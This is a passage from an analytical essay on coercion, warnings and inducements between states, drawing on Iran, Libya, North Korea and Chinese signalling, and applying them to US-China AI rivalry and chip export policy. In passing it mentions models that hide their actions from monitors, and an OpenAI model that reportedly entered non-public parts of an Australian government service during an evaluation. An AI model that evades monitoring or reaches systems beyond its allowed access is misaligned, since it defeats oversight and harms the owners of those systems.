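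Finally, a government that complies by opening its laboratories may reveal past cheating, which can lead to new demands. In the 1990s Iraq admitted only what it thought inspectors already knew about its weapons programmes, and Saddam Hussein eventually told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. The threatening state can address this problem by disclosing what it already knows about the target's activities, so that the target gives less away by complying. Before Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, the United States and Britain showed it some of their intelligence on the black market that had supplied it. In 2011, American and British air power helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi.

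Some evidence fits this account less well. Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work in 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, although nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly replies that this was only a partial concession and that Iran moved to work it could more easily deny. In Sechser's data, threats with a show of force succeeded four times as often as those without one. That would be odd if military preparations usually raised *q* as much as *p*. The difference may arise because the states that prepare for war are the ones that care most, but it also seems likely that many targets doubt the threat more than the promise, in which case a show of force would help.

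### Power and a reputation for restraint

Cebul and colleagues tested these ideas in a survey experiment with 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatens to harass American forces in the East China Sea if Washington refuses.

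The researchers randomly varied two facts. Participants read either that China was militarily superior in the region or that the United States was. They also read either that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over another group of islands or that it had since pressed Vietnam for more concessions. Participants then judged how likely China was to act if the United States refused, how likely it was to act even if the United States gave in, and how firmly the United States should resist.

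Chinese superiority made the threat about 0.4 points more credible on a five-point scale and the assurance about 0.2 points less credible. A record of restraint made the assurance about 0.3 points more credible, had no clear effect on the threat's credibility, and made participants about 13% less willing to resist. Chinese superiority also reduced resistance, so on balance it helped coercion in this scenario. Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical participant thought China was no more likely than not to carry out its threat, which left plenty of room for superiority to make the threat more credible. If a target already believes the threat, extra power may do little except make the assurance less credible.

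The participants were ordinary citizens with nothing at stake. Cebul and colleagues expect officials to reason similarly, and found similar results among participants who most resembled policymakers. A more serious limitation is that the scenario gave one clear example of China's past behavior, while real governments have long, mixed records that rivals interpret with suspicion. Still, the experiment suggests that a government could make its promises more credible without weakening its threats, though it would have to start well before a crisis.

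### What Iran got for complying

In its 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and five other powers, Iran agreed to cut its stockpile of enriched uranium by 98% and its operating centrifuges by two-thirds, and to accept closer inspection. In return it received nearly $100 billion in sanctions relief, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran*. Pauly accepts that severe sanctions and the threat of force helped bring Iran to the table, but attributes the deal mainly to better assurance. The Obama administration separated the nuclear dispute from those over Iran's missiles and foreign policy, and limited Congress's role in sanctions relief. Iran negotiated seriously only once an Israeli attack had become less likely, which is hard to explain if only credible threats mattered.

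In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal and reimposed sanctions to seek a broader one. Ghosh points out in *For Iran, Trump's Threats Are Credible. His Promises Are Not* that inspectors had certified that Iran was complying. Iran began to abandon its commitments a year after the withdrawal and eventually enriched uranium to 60%, according to The Washington Times (2026). The deal's limit was 3.67%, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90%.

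New talks between Iran and the United States began on 12 April 2025, according to the chronology in The Iran Primer. Israel, which opposed the talks, attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites eight days later. Negotiations later resumed. The Arms Control Association notes that they were still under way when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran had refused to end all enrichment.

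The two sides agreed a ceasefire in April and an interim deal in June, but each accuses the other of breaking the deal. Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) describes a possible new attack and a possible opening for talks in November. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025 and that Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium.

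The strikes set Iran's nuclear programme back. They destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, and the head of American intelligence testified in March 2026 that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the first attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*. The strikes worked as denial, by physically reducing what Iran could do, but they have not worked so far as coercion. They also left inspectors knowing less about Iran's uranium than before.

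Kelanic and Kavanagh, of the think tank Defense Priorities, argue that threats and strikes may have little effect unless Iran's leaders believe that giving way would spare them. *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran* (2026) also attributes Iran's refusal to give way to unclear and changing American aims, which at times included regime change. Iran's leaders had far more to lose from such demands than from the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal. An article in Small Wars Journal adds that coercion depends on the threat of further harm, and that the attackers had few believable threats left after killing much of Iran's leadership in the opening strikes.

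A future target would probably conclude that one president's promise may not bind the next, and that negotiating offers little protection. It might also decide that stopping short of a weapon is dangerous. For years Iran stayed close to being able to build a bomb without building one. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) judges that this strategy failed because it risked provoking the attack Iran hoped to avoid. In Brown University's *A nuclear security scholar's take on recent military actions in Iran* (2026), Pauly suggests that Iran's next leaders may believe their predecessors should have tried to build a bomb sooner.

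Libya's example will not necessarily end bargaining. Iran agreed to the 2015 nuclear deal only four years after Qaddafi's fall. But the next target will probably want more of its reward in advance, or insist on keeping the means to restart its programme if the other side breaks its word.

### Demanding that a rival slow its AI work

"Slow down" is too vague a demand for a rival to know when it has complied. A limit on the computing power used in any one training run is clearer, but a laboratory could stay within it and still make progress through better algorithms.

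The threatening state must also be able to tell whether the rival is complying. Suppose it would impose the $100 billion embargo in 90% of cases where it concluded that the rival was cheating, and never otherwise. If it detects cheating 60% of the time and wrongly accuses a compliant rival 30% of the time, the chance of an embargo is 54% if the rival cheats (*p*) and 27% if it complies (*q*). Complying then saves the rival only $27 billion in expected harm, so a rival that would lose $30 billion by slowing down refuses, even though neither side doubts the other's resolve or good faith. If inspectors could detect 90% of cheating and make false accusations only 5% of the time, complying would save the rival about $77 billion.

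Such accuracy would be hard to achieve from outside a data centre. Inspectors can measure uranium, but they still lost track of Iran's stockpile when they lost access. Letting inspectors inside would help, though they might learn about the rival's methods and the layout of its facilities, which would be useful to anyone planning sabotage. The threatening state could reduce the rival's fear of exposure by sharing what it already knew, at some risk to its intelligence sources.

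A compliant rival might also be less safe once it had fallen behind. When Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938, it gave up its border fortifications too and was then less able to resist further demands. If slowing down would weaken a rival in a similar way, the harm it could suffer after complying, *h*₂, may be greater than the harm in the original threat. It will then comply only if

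*p* × *h* − *q* × *h*₂ > *v*

In the first embargo example, the rival gave way because it put *p* at 90% and *q* at 10%. Suppose instead that falling behind would expose it to a $700 billion loss. The expected harm is then $90 billion if it refuses and $70 billion if it complies. Complying reduces the expected harm by $20 billion, which is less than the $30 billion cost of slowing down, so the rival refuses even though it thinks betrayal unlikely.

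A government may want to slow a rival because it believes a lead in AI would be decisive. If the rival shares that belief, it has good reason to think that complying with the government's demands would be dangerous. A promise not to exploit the lead might help, but the rival would have to trust that promise when it would be easiest to break.

A rival with nuclear weapons is in a better position than Libya was, because it could still retaliate against an attack after falling behind in AI. Pauly expects promises to be more credible between states of similar strength, since each can punish the other for breaking them. But the rival's ability to retaliate also makes the original threat less believable, at least if it is a threat of force.

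Some demands are less dangerous for a rival to comply with than others. A laboratory that pauses training but keeps its chips and staff can start again if the other side breaks the agreement. If both countries slow down, neither has to fall further behind. Safety testing would burden the rival less than a slowdown and hardly weaken it, so a milder threat might be enough to secure it.

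## How warnings work

A warning changes a rival's behaviour by telling it something it did not know, without requiring the speaker to commit to anything new. In the earlier embargo table, the rival gets 3 if it goes ahead and keeps its trade, 1 if it goes ahead and loses it, and 2 if it holds back. It will therefore go ahead if it thinks an embargo is less than 50% likely. If it puts the chance at 30%, going ahead is worth 2.4 on average. A warning that convinces it the chance is 70% lowers that to 1.6, and it holds back. A rival that already believed 70% would learn nothing, so warnings are useful mainly against rivals that have misjudged something.

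### A likely reaction or a shared danger

Some warnings are about what the speaker will probably do. In May 2026 the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, told President Trump that disagreement over Taiwan could lead to conflict, according to The Standard's *Trump lauds biggest summit as Xi talks tackle trade Iran* (2026). Trump could not check this warning, because it depended on what Xi and his colleagues would want to do in a crisis.

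Other warnings are about a danger to both sides, such as an AI system its developers cannot control. The rival can often check these warnings for itself. If an American laboratory finds that a training method produces models that hide their actions from monitors, a Chinese laboratory can run the same tests on its own models. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes how alarm in Washington and Beijing over Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, led officials to discuss reviving talks on an emergency channel.

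### Why a rival might believe costless words

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if making it does the speaker no direct harm and doesn't commit them to anything. If two states' interests are completely opposed, cheap talk is useless, because a state would say whatever helped it, true or not. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can convey information when interests partly overlap.

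Suppose the risk that a project escapes control is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 20%, and only the speaker knows the true figure. The rival would stop if it expected a risk above 12%. With no further information it expects 10%, so it carries on. If the speaker would want the project stopped only when the risk was above 8%, its warning implies a risk between 8% and 20%. The average is 14%, so the rival stops. But a speaker that gains a lot from delaying the rival might give the same warning whenever the risk was above 2%. The average would then be 11%, so the rival would carry on even if the true risk were 19%.

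States that deal with each other repeatedly also have a reputation to protect. The political scientist Anne Sartori argues that rivals stop believing a state they have caught bluffing, which gives states a reason to be honest most of the time. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, report that Sartori's study of military disputes from 1816 to 1993 found that diplomacy could change an adversary's mind about fighting, but only if the speaker had already built credibility by accepting the losses that come with using force. Neither Washington nor Beijing has had much chance to build a record of honest warnings about AI.

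Hostile words can also be informative because of how the other side might respond to them. In simple models of a crisis, a threatened state either gives way or refuses. In Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, it can also take other measures, such as mobilising troops or draining its opponent's resources. A state that provokes such measures by bluffing has harmed itself for nothing, so its words are some evidence of its intentions. For the same reason, a state that does intend to fight may keep quiet, even when speaking up would have avoided the war. A government considering a cyberattack on a rival's laboratory has a similar reason for silence, since the laboratory would improve its defences if warned.

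### Costless threats in the laboratory

Tingley and Walter tested cheap talk in a game played by students for money. A defender faced eight entrants in turn, and each entrant chose whether to challenge. A third of the defenders were "strong", meaning they earned more by fighting a challenger than by giving way. The rest earned 160 points for giving way and 70 for fighting. Entrants didn't know which type they faced, but they could see how the defender had responded to earlier challenges. The students played the whole game five times without communicating. They then played a version in which the defender sent each entrant a private message saying whether it would fight.

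By Schelling's test, "I will fight" is a warning from a strong defender and a threat from a weak one. Defenders sent it 91% of the time, so entrants should have learned almost nothing from it. Even if every strong defender sent it, receiving it would raise the chance of facing one only from 33% to about 37%. Yet in the first period, 38% of entrants who received the message challenged, compared with 83% when defenders could not communicate. In the second period, if nobody had yet challenged the defender, the message cut challenges from 100% to 52%. After that the effect disappeared, as entrants learned more from defenders' past actions than from the message.

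Weak defenders also became about 16 percentage points more likely to fight in the first period, although nobody would have punished them for breaking their word. Tingley and Walter suggest that sending the message may have shown that a defender understood the game, or that some people dislike being inconsistent.

The experiment had only 16 students playing entrants, and the version with messages always came second, so practice may explain part of the change. The United States and China have watched each other for decades, which makes them more like players in the later periods, when messages no longer deterred anyone. But each knows less about how the other would react to an AI crisis, so an early warning might have more effect there.

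### Confronting a rival with proof

A speaker without a reputation for honesty can provide evidence instead. Nutt and Pauly (2021), in *Caught Red-Handed*, examine what states do with proof that another state has broken an international norm, using nuclear cases from Taiwan, Libya, South Africa and North Korea. A discoverer with a lot of leverage can confront the culprit in private and threaten to publish, which gives the culprit a chance to stop without public humiliation. A discoverer with less leverage is more likely to share the proof with states that have more. If it distrusts those states, it publishes the proof, because they would look hypocritical if they did nothing.

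In 1977, the Soviet Union had little influence over South Africa, so it told the United States about an apparent nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. Western governments pressured South Africa, and no test took place.

Private confrontation combines a warning with a threat. Showing the culprit proof warns it that its secret is known, and offering to keep quiet in return for compliance is blackmail. Nutt and Pauly show how this can work, but not how often it does, because they studied only four cases, chosen to explore a theory.

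Outsiders can see little of what a data centre is doing, so convincing proof about an AI project would probably have to come from an informant or stolen computer records. Showing this proof to the rival could expose the source. A summary would protect the source, but the rival could dismiss it more easily.

Publishing proof of a violation can also weaken the rule it was meant to defend. Carnegie and Carson, in *Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that states feel less shame about a violation once they learn how common violations are, and that news of a violation can endanger a rule when it reveals a direct threat to other states. Proof of one secret superintelligence project might persuade other governments to start their own.

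### China's vocabulary of warnings

Chinese governments have often warned adversaries in carefully graded language before using force. Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, a study for the US National Defense University, track both the source and the wording of these warnings. A comment at a foreign ministry briefing carries less authority than a formal ministry statement, which carries less than a statement by the government. In the party newspaper, *People's Daily*, editorials carry more authority than articles by its "commentator". The wording ranges from telling an adversary that it is "playing with fire" to saying that China will certainly counterattack if attacked.

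The months before China's attack on Vietnam in 1979 show both scales rising:

| Date | Speaker | Message to Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July 1978 | Regional officials | Protest over border incidents |
| 7 November | Foreign ministry | China has shown "the greatest restraint and forbearance", which is not weakness |
| 10 November | *People's Daily* editorial | Do not "turn a deaf ear to China's warnings" |
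| 13 December | Foreign ministry | China's forbearance has a limit |
| 25 December | *People's Daily* editorial | Vietnam has "gone far enough" and cannot complain later that it had no warning |
| 17 February 1979 | Chinese government | China is "forced to counterattack" |

Godwin and Miller think the editorial of 10 November implied that China was prepared to use force, and that the one of 25 December conveyed that it had decided to. China attacked 54 days later. Vietnam therefore had notice that an attack was likely, but not where or when it would happen.

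China also used the same language over Taiwan in 1991, 1995–96, 1999 and 2003–04, but did not attack the island in any of these crises. In 1995–96 it fired missiles into nearby waters, and in 1999 its warnings reached the highest levels of authority and sharpness. Perhaps the warnings worked, or perhaps Beijing never meant to attack. The language is a better guide to how seriously Beijing takes a dispute than to what it will do next.

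Godwin and Miller also knew how each crisis had ended, which makes turning points easier to spot than they would have been as they happened. An NDU Press essay (2021) later compared China's past practice with its signalling in the Ladakh border crisis with India. That crisis was still going on at the time, and a single case cannot establish how often a given phrase precedes force. The phrases also come from military disputes, so they may mean something different in an argument over chips.

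### The US-China channel for AI incidents

For years, most discussion of AI dangers between the United States and China was unofficial. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have brought experts together since 2019, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits them with helping to prepare the two governments' May 2024 meeting in Geneva. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, points out that more than two years then passed without another official dialogue on AI.

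In September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The American one uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, while the Chinese one uses "AI". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

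US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. That would cover an AI system that had already caused trouble, but it might not cover a laboratory's discovery that a method looked dangerous if nothing had gone wrong yet. The governments could still raise such a discovery in the dialogue.

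Bessent said the channel was still being set up, and by mid-November there was no public record of either side using it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that the governments had not said who would staff it, which incidents they would report, or what should happen after an alert.

An accident can look like an attack. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. If it had entered a Chinese government system instead, Beijing might have assumed that Washington was behind it. A quick message explaining the accident could prevent that mistake, but a government carrying out a real attack would also have reason to send one. The recipient would therefore need evidence, such as a record of the model's actions,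 and an agreed way to examine it.

The record of earlier hotlines between the United States and China is not encouraging. Godwin and Miller report that neither president used the presidential hotline after an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. The defence ministries set up another in 2008, but a caller had to propose a time and topic and wait for the other side to agree. China cut it off twice over American arms sales to Taiwan. An AI channel will be of little use in a crisis if either government can close it to protest about something else.

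### Repetition and suspicion

A rival can easily mistake a warning about the speaker's own reaction for a threat, and Chinese statements add to the confusion by presenting force as something the adversary compels China to use. The rival may then refuse to back down, even if the speaker only meant to inform it.

Repeated warnings also lose force. The Standard called Xi's warning about Taiwan "stark", but CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) found it largely consistent with what China had said before. Yu, in *China’s Rage Machine*, dismisses similar Chinese language as "almost ritualistic". A government that uses its strongest phrases in routine disputes will have no stronger ones for a serious dispute. Foreign analysts can partly make up for this by watching for changes in the wording or in the rank of the speaker, as Godwin and Miller recommend.

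A rival may also suspect that a speaker warning of a shared danger has invented or exaggerated it to slow the rival down. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race. Bessent had given them some grounds for distrust in May. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports him saying that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead, and that the United States would roll out its own practices and values to the world. Washington then tightened chip restrictions in November while setting up the incident channel. Washington may look to Beijing like the speaker in the earlier example that would warn of any risk above 2%.

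Not everyone in China shares this suspicion. A commentator quoted by China Daily calls cooperation on shared AI risks "responsible self-protection". *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes keeping export controls out of the talks and sending technical experts along with senior officials. Sending experts would help because they can exchange tests that each side runs on its own models, so neither has to take the other's word for the result. A government could also show that it believes its own warning by pausing the work it warns about.

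Some dangers are hard to demonstrate without making them worse. If a laboratory finds that a new training method makes models much more capable and harder to control, the evidence most likely to convince a rival may include enough detail for the rival to copy the method. The laboratory could share only the tests that revealed the problem, but a rival that has not built such a model would have nothing to run them on.

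## How inducements and promises of restraint work

A rival that doubts a warning may still change course if it gets something in return. Pauly (2025), in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, distinguishes such inducements from the assurance that forms part of a threat. In talks in 2019, the United States offered to lift some sanctions on North Korea and provide aid and investment if it gave up its nuclear weapons. Pauly counts the aid and investment as inducements and the sanctions relief as assurance, because lifting sanctions would only have ended a punishment.

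### From offer to payment

A government first has to find a benefit that the rival wants and can't easily get elsewhere. It then has to attach a condition that both sides can check, such as publishing certain test results before each release.

One side also has to make its concession first, and it may get nothing in return. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025, after the United States and China had accused each other of breaking a tariff truce, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States would lift its latest restrictions only once Chinese rare earths started to flow. Those terms left China with the risk of acting first.

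Paying in stages reduces the risk that the rival takes the reward without complying. Suppose a reward is worth $40 billion to a rival and complying would cost it $30 billion. If the government hands over the whole reward first, the rival gains $40 billion by doing nothing but only $10 billion by complying. Now suppose the government splits the bargain into ten stages, each exchanging a $4 billion reward for compliance that costs the rival $3 billion. The government still pays first at each stage, but stops for good if the rival cheats. Cheating at the first stage earns the rival $4 billion, while completing all ten earns it $10 billion, so it complies.

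But with three stages left, the rival can earn $3 billion by complying or $4 billion by taking the next payment and cheating. A government that foresees this won't pay for the last three stages. The seventh stage then becomes the last, so the rival has a reason to cheat there instead, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier stage, back to the first. The two sides can avoid this by setting no end date, for example by trading a regular supply of chips for continuing inspections. Or the government can hold back a large final payment until the rival has finished, though the rival then has to trust the government to pay it.

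How payments are staged also depends on how quickly inspectors can detect cheating. If they need a year, a dishonest rival can collect a year of payments before it is caught.

If a target believes its opponent is bent on punishing it, the offer of a concession gives it some reason to reconsider, especially if the concession is unpopular in the opponent's own country. In August 2013 the United States offered to let Iran keep a limited capacity to enrich uranium, which Pauly says helped to speed up the secret talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal.

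### Should a government pay at all?

The usual objection to inducements, which Baldwin raised, is that they reward bad behaviour. This is a serious worry when a dangerous project is cheap to start, but less so for advanced AI, because nobody would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres just to be paid to leave them idle. A rival is more likely to put off safety tests it had meant to run anyway, in the hope of being paid to run them.

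A rival may also take the reward and ask for more. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor at Yongbyon. It later restarted the reactor, and in 2007 it agreed to shut it down again in return for fuel oil and other benefits. A government can guard against this by paying for steps that are hard to undo, such as destroying equipment, or by making small payments that continue only while the rival complies.

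The most important objection for AI is that the reward may strengthen the rival. Pauly warns against inducements that shift the balance of power, because a stronger rival has less reason to keep its side of the bargain. The usual answer is to offer something with little military value, which is easy enough with food or medicine but much harder with chips.

According to Pauly, scholars generally find that diplomacy is more likely to succeed when it includes rewards, even though the target may exploit the offer or read it as weakness. Rewards may look more effective than they are because governments offer them mainly to rivals that already seem willing to deal.

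### North Korea and Libya

The 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea exchanged rewards for restraint in stages. North Korea froze its plutonium programme, including two larger reactors still under construction, and let inspectors monitor the site. In return, an American-led consortium would supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and build two light-water reactors, with a target date of 2003. These reactors are less suitable for making bomb material and would have needed imported fuel, so the reward did relatively little to strengthen North Korea militarily. North Korea had to account fully for its past plutonium production before the key nuclear parts arrived, but did not have to finish dismantling its old reactors until the new ones were complete.

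Neither side kept its commitments well. Oil deliveries often ran late, and the builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea bought technology from Pakistan to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. American officials confronted North Korea about this in October 2002, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006.

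Some scholars blame the failure on the slow progress with the reactors, but Pauly points out that North Korea cheated anyway. Both explanations fit a staged bargain that either side could abandon. Still, the freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years, and North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. For a government that wanted to delay a weapon, this was worth supplying some fuel oil, even though it did not lead to permanent disarmament.

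Libya's 2003 bargain required steps that could not be undone. Libya announced in December that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and within weeks American aircraft were flying its centrifuge equipment to Tennessee. The United States lifted most trade sanctions in 2004 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. Under a separate settlement over the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing, Libya agreed to pay compensation in stages as sanctions and other restrictions on it were lifted. It promised each victim's family $10 million, with $4 million to be paid when the United Nations ended its sanctions, $4 million when the United States did, and $2 million when Libya came off the terrorism list.

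Once the equipment was gone, Libya had little left to bargain with. In November 2009 it delayed the removal of its last highly enriched uranium for about a month, complaining that the West had not rewarded it enough. The American and British governments helped overthrow Qaddafi in 2011. They could say they had never promised to protect him from an uprising, but North Korea now cites Libya as a reason never to disarm.

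North Korea may be drawing too strong a lesson from Libya. Libya was far from having a bomb in 2003, and many of its centrifuges were still in crates, so Qaddafi gave up less protection than his later overthrow suggests. But another eight years of work might have brought Libya much closer to a bomb, and a government asked to give up a lead in AI will probably remember what happened to Qaddafi rather than how little progress his program had made.

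### What the United States got for its chips

American sales of two Nvidia chips to China are the main test so far of compute as an inducement. Nvidia designed the weaker one, the H20, to comply with earlier export controls. The US government blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had put the chip "in the trade deal with the magnets", according to PC Gamer, meaning the rare earth magnets whose export China had restricted that spring. Each government was therefore easing restrictions it had imposed only months earlier, and the H20 was a reward for trade concessions rather than for anything China did about AI.

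In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms in January. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or exceed half the number of the same chips shipped to American customers. The buyer must screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely, and an American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

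The government also takes a 25% cut through an import tariff. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips, which incur the tariff when they pass through the United States for testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) questions whether this is legal, since Congress has barred fees connected with export licences and the Constitution bars taxes on exports. Chip companies may have little reason to sue, because a government that lost its cut could refuse the licences.

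The conditions that the Bureau of Industry and Security describes concern American supply, military users and the chips' specifications. None requires the Chinese government to do anything, such as publish safety tests, limit training runs or admit inspectors. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, justified the sales in a Bureau announcement by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The decision followed wider trade talks, so Beijing may have given something in return, but there is no public sign of a concession on AI. The arrangement looks more like an ordinary sale, with a tax, than an inducement to develop AI differently.

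Defenders of selling Nvidia chips to China hoped the sales would give Washington leverage later. Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that Washington wanted to sell China enough for "their developers [to] get addicted to the American technology stack", as Quartz reported. If Chinese engineers write their software for Nvidia chips, switching to Huawei becomes expensive, and Huawei earns less to spend on improving its own chips. Washington could then threaten to cut off the supply. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

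The argument assumes that Washington is willing to use this leverage. A cut-off would cost Nvidia its sales and the Treasury its 25% share, so both would have reason to oppose it. A cut-off would also work only if it came before China could build adequate chips of its own.

The main counterargument is that compute is what the two countries are competing over. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that the rule would let China buy the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. That is more than twice what Chinese factories would probably make in 2026, and CNAS judges it enough to train models as good as the best American ones. A later cut-off could stop new deliveries but could not take back the models China had already trained. CNAS concedes that the American lead would still widen if American compute kept tripling every year while sales to China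 stayed fixed.

CNAS also considers most of the conditions unenforceable. Chips can change hands once they are in China, and Chinese law obliges companies to help the military and security services, so few would report a military customer. There was also a risk of inviting new demands, because a rival that has obtained relief from a security control in exchange for magnets has reason to try again. In July 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) warned against blurring the line between national security policy and trade policy.

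### Beijing turns most of the chips away

Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200 but did not ban it outright. In January 2026 customs officials reportedly said the chips could not enter, while other officials told companies to avoid buying them "unless necessary", according to CNAS. David Sacks, then advising Trump on AI, complained that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). By late February Nvidia had sold none, an American official told Congress (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*). In July Kessler still spoke of a "very small quantity" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

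China began to let some H200 chips in that summer. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. The United States apparently allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that by November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese officials wanted companies to use foreign chips for training and Chinese chips for running finished models.

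The American supply then stopped as well. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not say why, or whether sales would resume. At typical prices, $2.4 billion buys fewer than 100,000 H200s, so most of the reported Hong Kong stockpile cannot have come from that quarter's sales to China.

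Chinese companies clearly wanted the chips. By the end of October an H200 server cost about three times as much on the mainland as a year earlier. But the government held back, and it had heard American officials say publicly that they aimed to make China dependent. Lutnick's remark probably made the offer less attractive, because Beijing could see from it that accepting the chips would give Washington leverage over China.

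The H200 sales did not test whether offering chips would persuade Beijing to develop AI more safely, because Washington never asked for that. But if Beijing refused most of the chips when they came with no political conditions, it is unlikely to accept foreign inspectors in exchange for them. It might value newer chips more, or a guarantee of lasting supply. However, selling newer chips would give away more of the American lead, and a guarantee is hard to believe when both governments have changed their policies so often.

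### Cloud access, shared benefits and safety research

Renting out computing power has advantages over selling chips, because the owner can see how much a customer uses, raise or lower the limit each month and stop the service at once. This makes it easy to deliver the inducement in stages. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* considers a version in which Chinese companies rent American chips only through large American cloud providers. The renter may worry that the provider will spy on its work or switch it off in the middle of a training run, and Beijing disliked depending even on chips it could keep. Washington's November restrictions on overseas data centres moved policy away from such rentals.

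As in Stafford and Trager's bargain, a leader can also offer a share in what its AI produces, such as new medicines or cheaper energy. This could reward restraint without giving the rival more compute. Medicines are fairly safe to share, but the rival could also use cheap energy to run data centres.

Timing is a harder problem, because the rival has to hold back now, while most of the benefits would arrive years later, when the leader might no longer need its cooperation. The leader could share the benefits as they arrive, for instance by licensing each new drug to the rival as soon as it is ready.

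Joint safety research is a poor bargaining chip. A leader that has found a way to stop AI systems from deceiving their operators is safer if its rival uses the method too, so the rival would have little reason to believe a threat to withhold it. The leader does better to give such methods away, at least when they don't also make models more capable. Joint research can still help, because researchers who test systems together learn what the other side can verify, and a later agreement would depend on that.

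### Promising not to use a lead

These rewards would be worth little to a rival that expected the leader to destroy it later. Such a rival might launch a preventive attack, even at the risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They argue that such a promise would serve the United States by making a preventive war less likely, so it would not be an undue concession to an enemy.

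A promise of restraint has two special weaknesses. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a penalty for breaking the promise may look large today but mean little to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that the people who make the promise may leave office, or want different things once they could dominate everyone else. Americans elect a president every four years, and one president has already abandoned a predecessor's deal with Iran.

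Patell and Guest borrow four kinds of costly signal from research on international relations and add a fifth device, the foreclosure guarantee, which removes the option of attacking.

| Device | When the leader pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that voters and allies could punish it for breaking |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending money on a visible gesture |
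| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Paying for the upkeep of a base in another country |
| Reducible cost | Now, with the cost recovered if it keeps the promise | Assets that a third party holds and may confiscate |
| Foreclosure guarantee | It loses the ability to attack | Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack |

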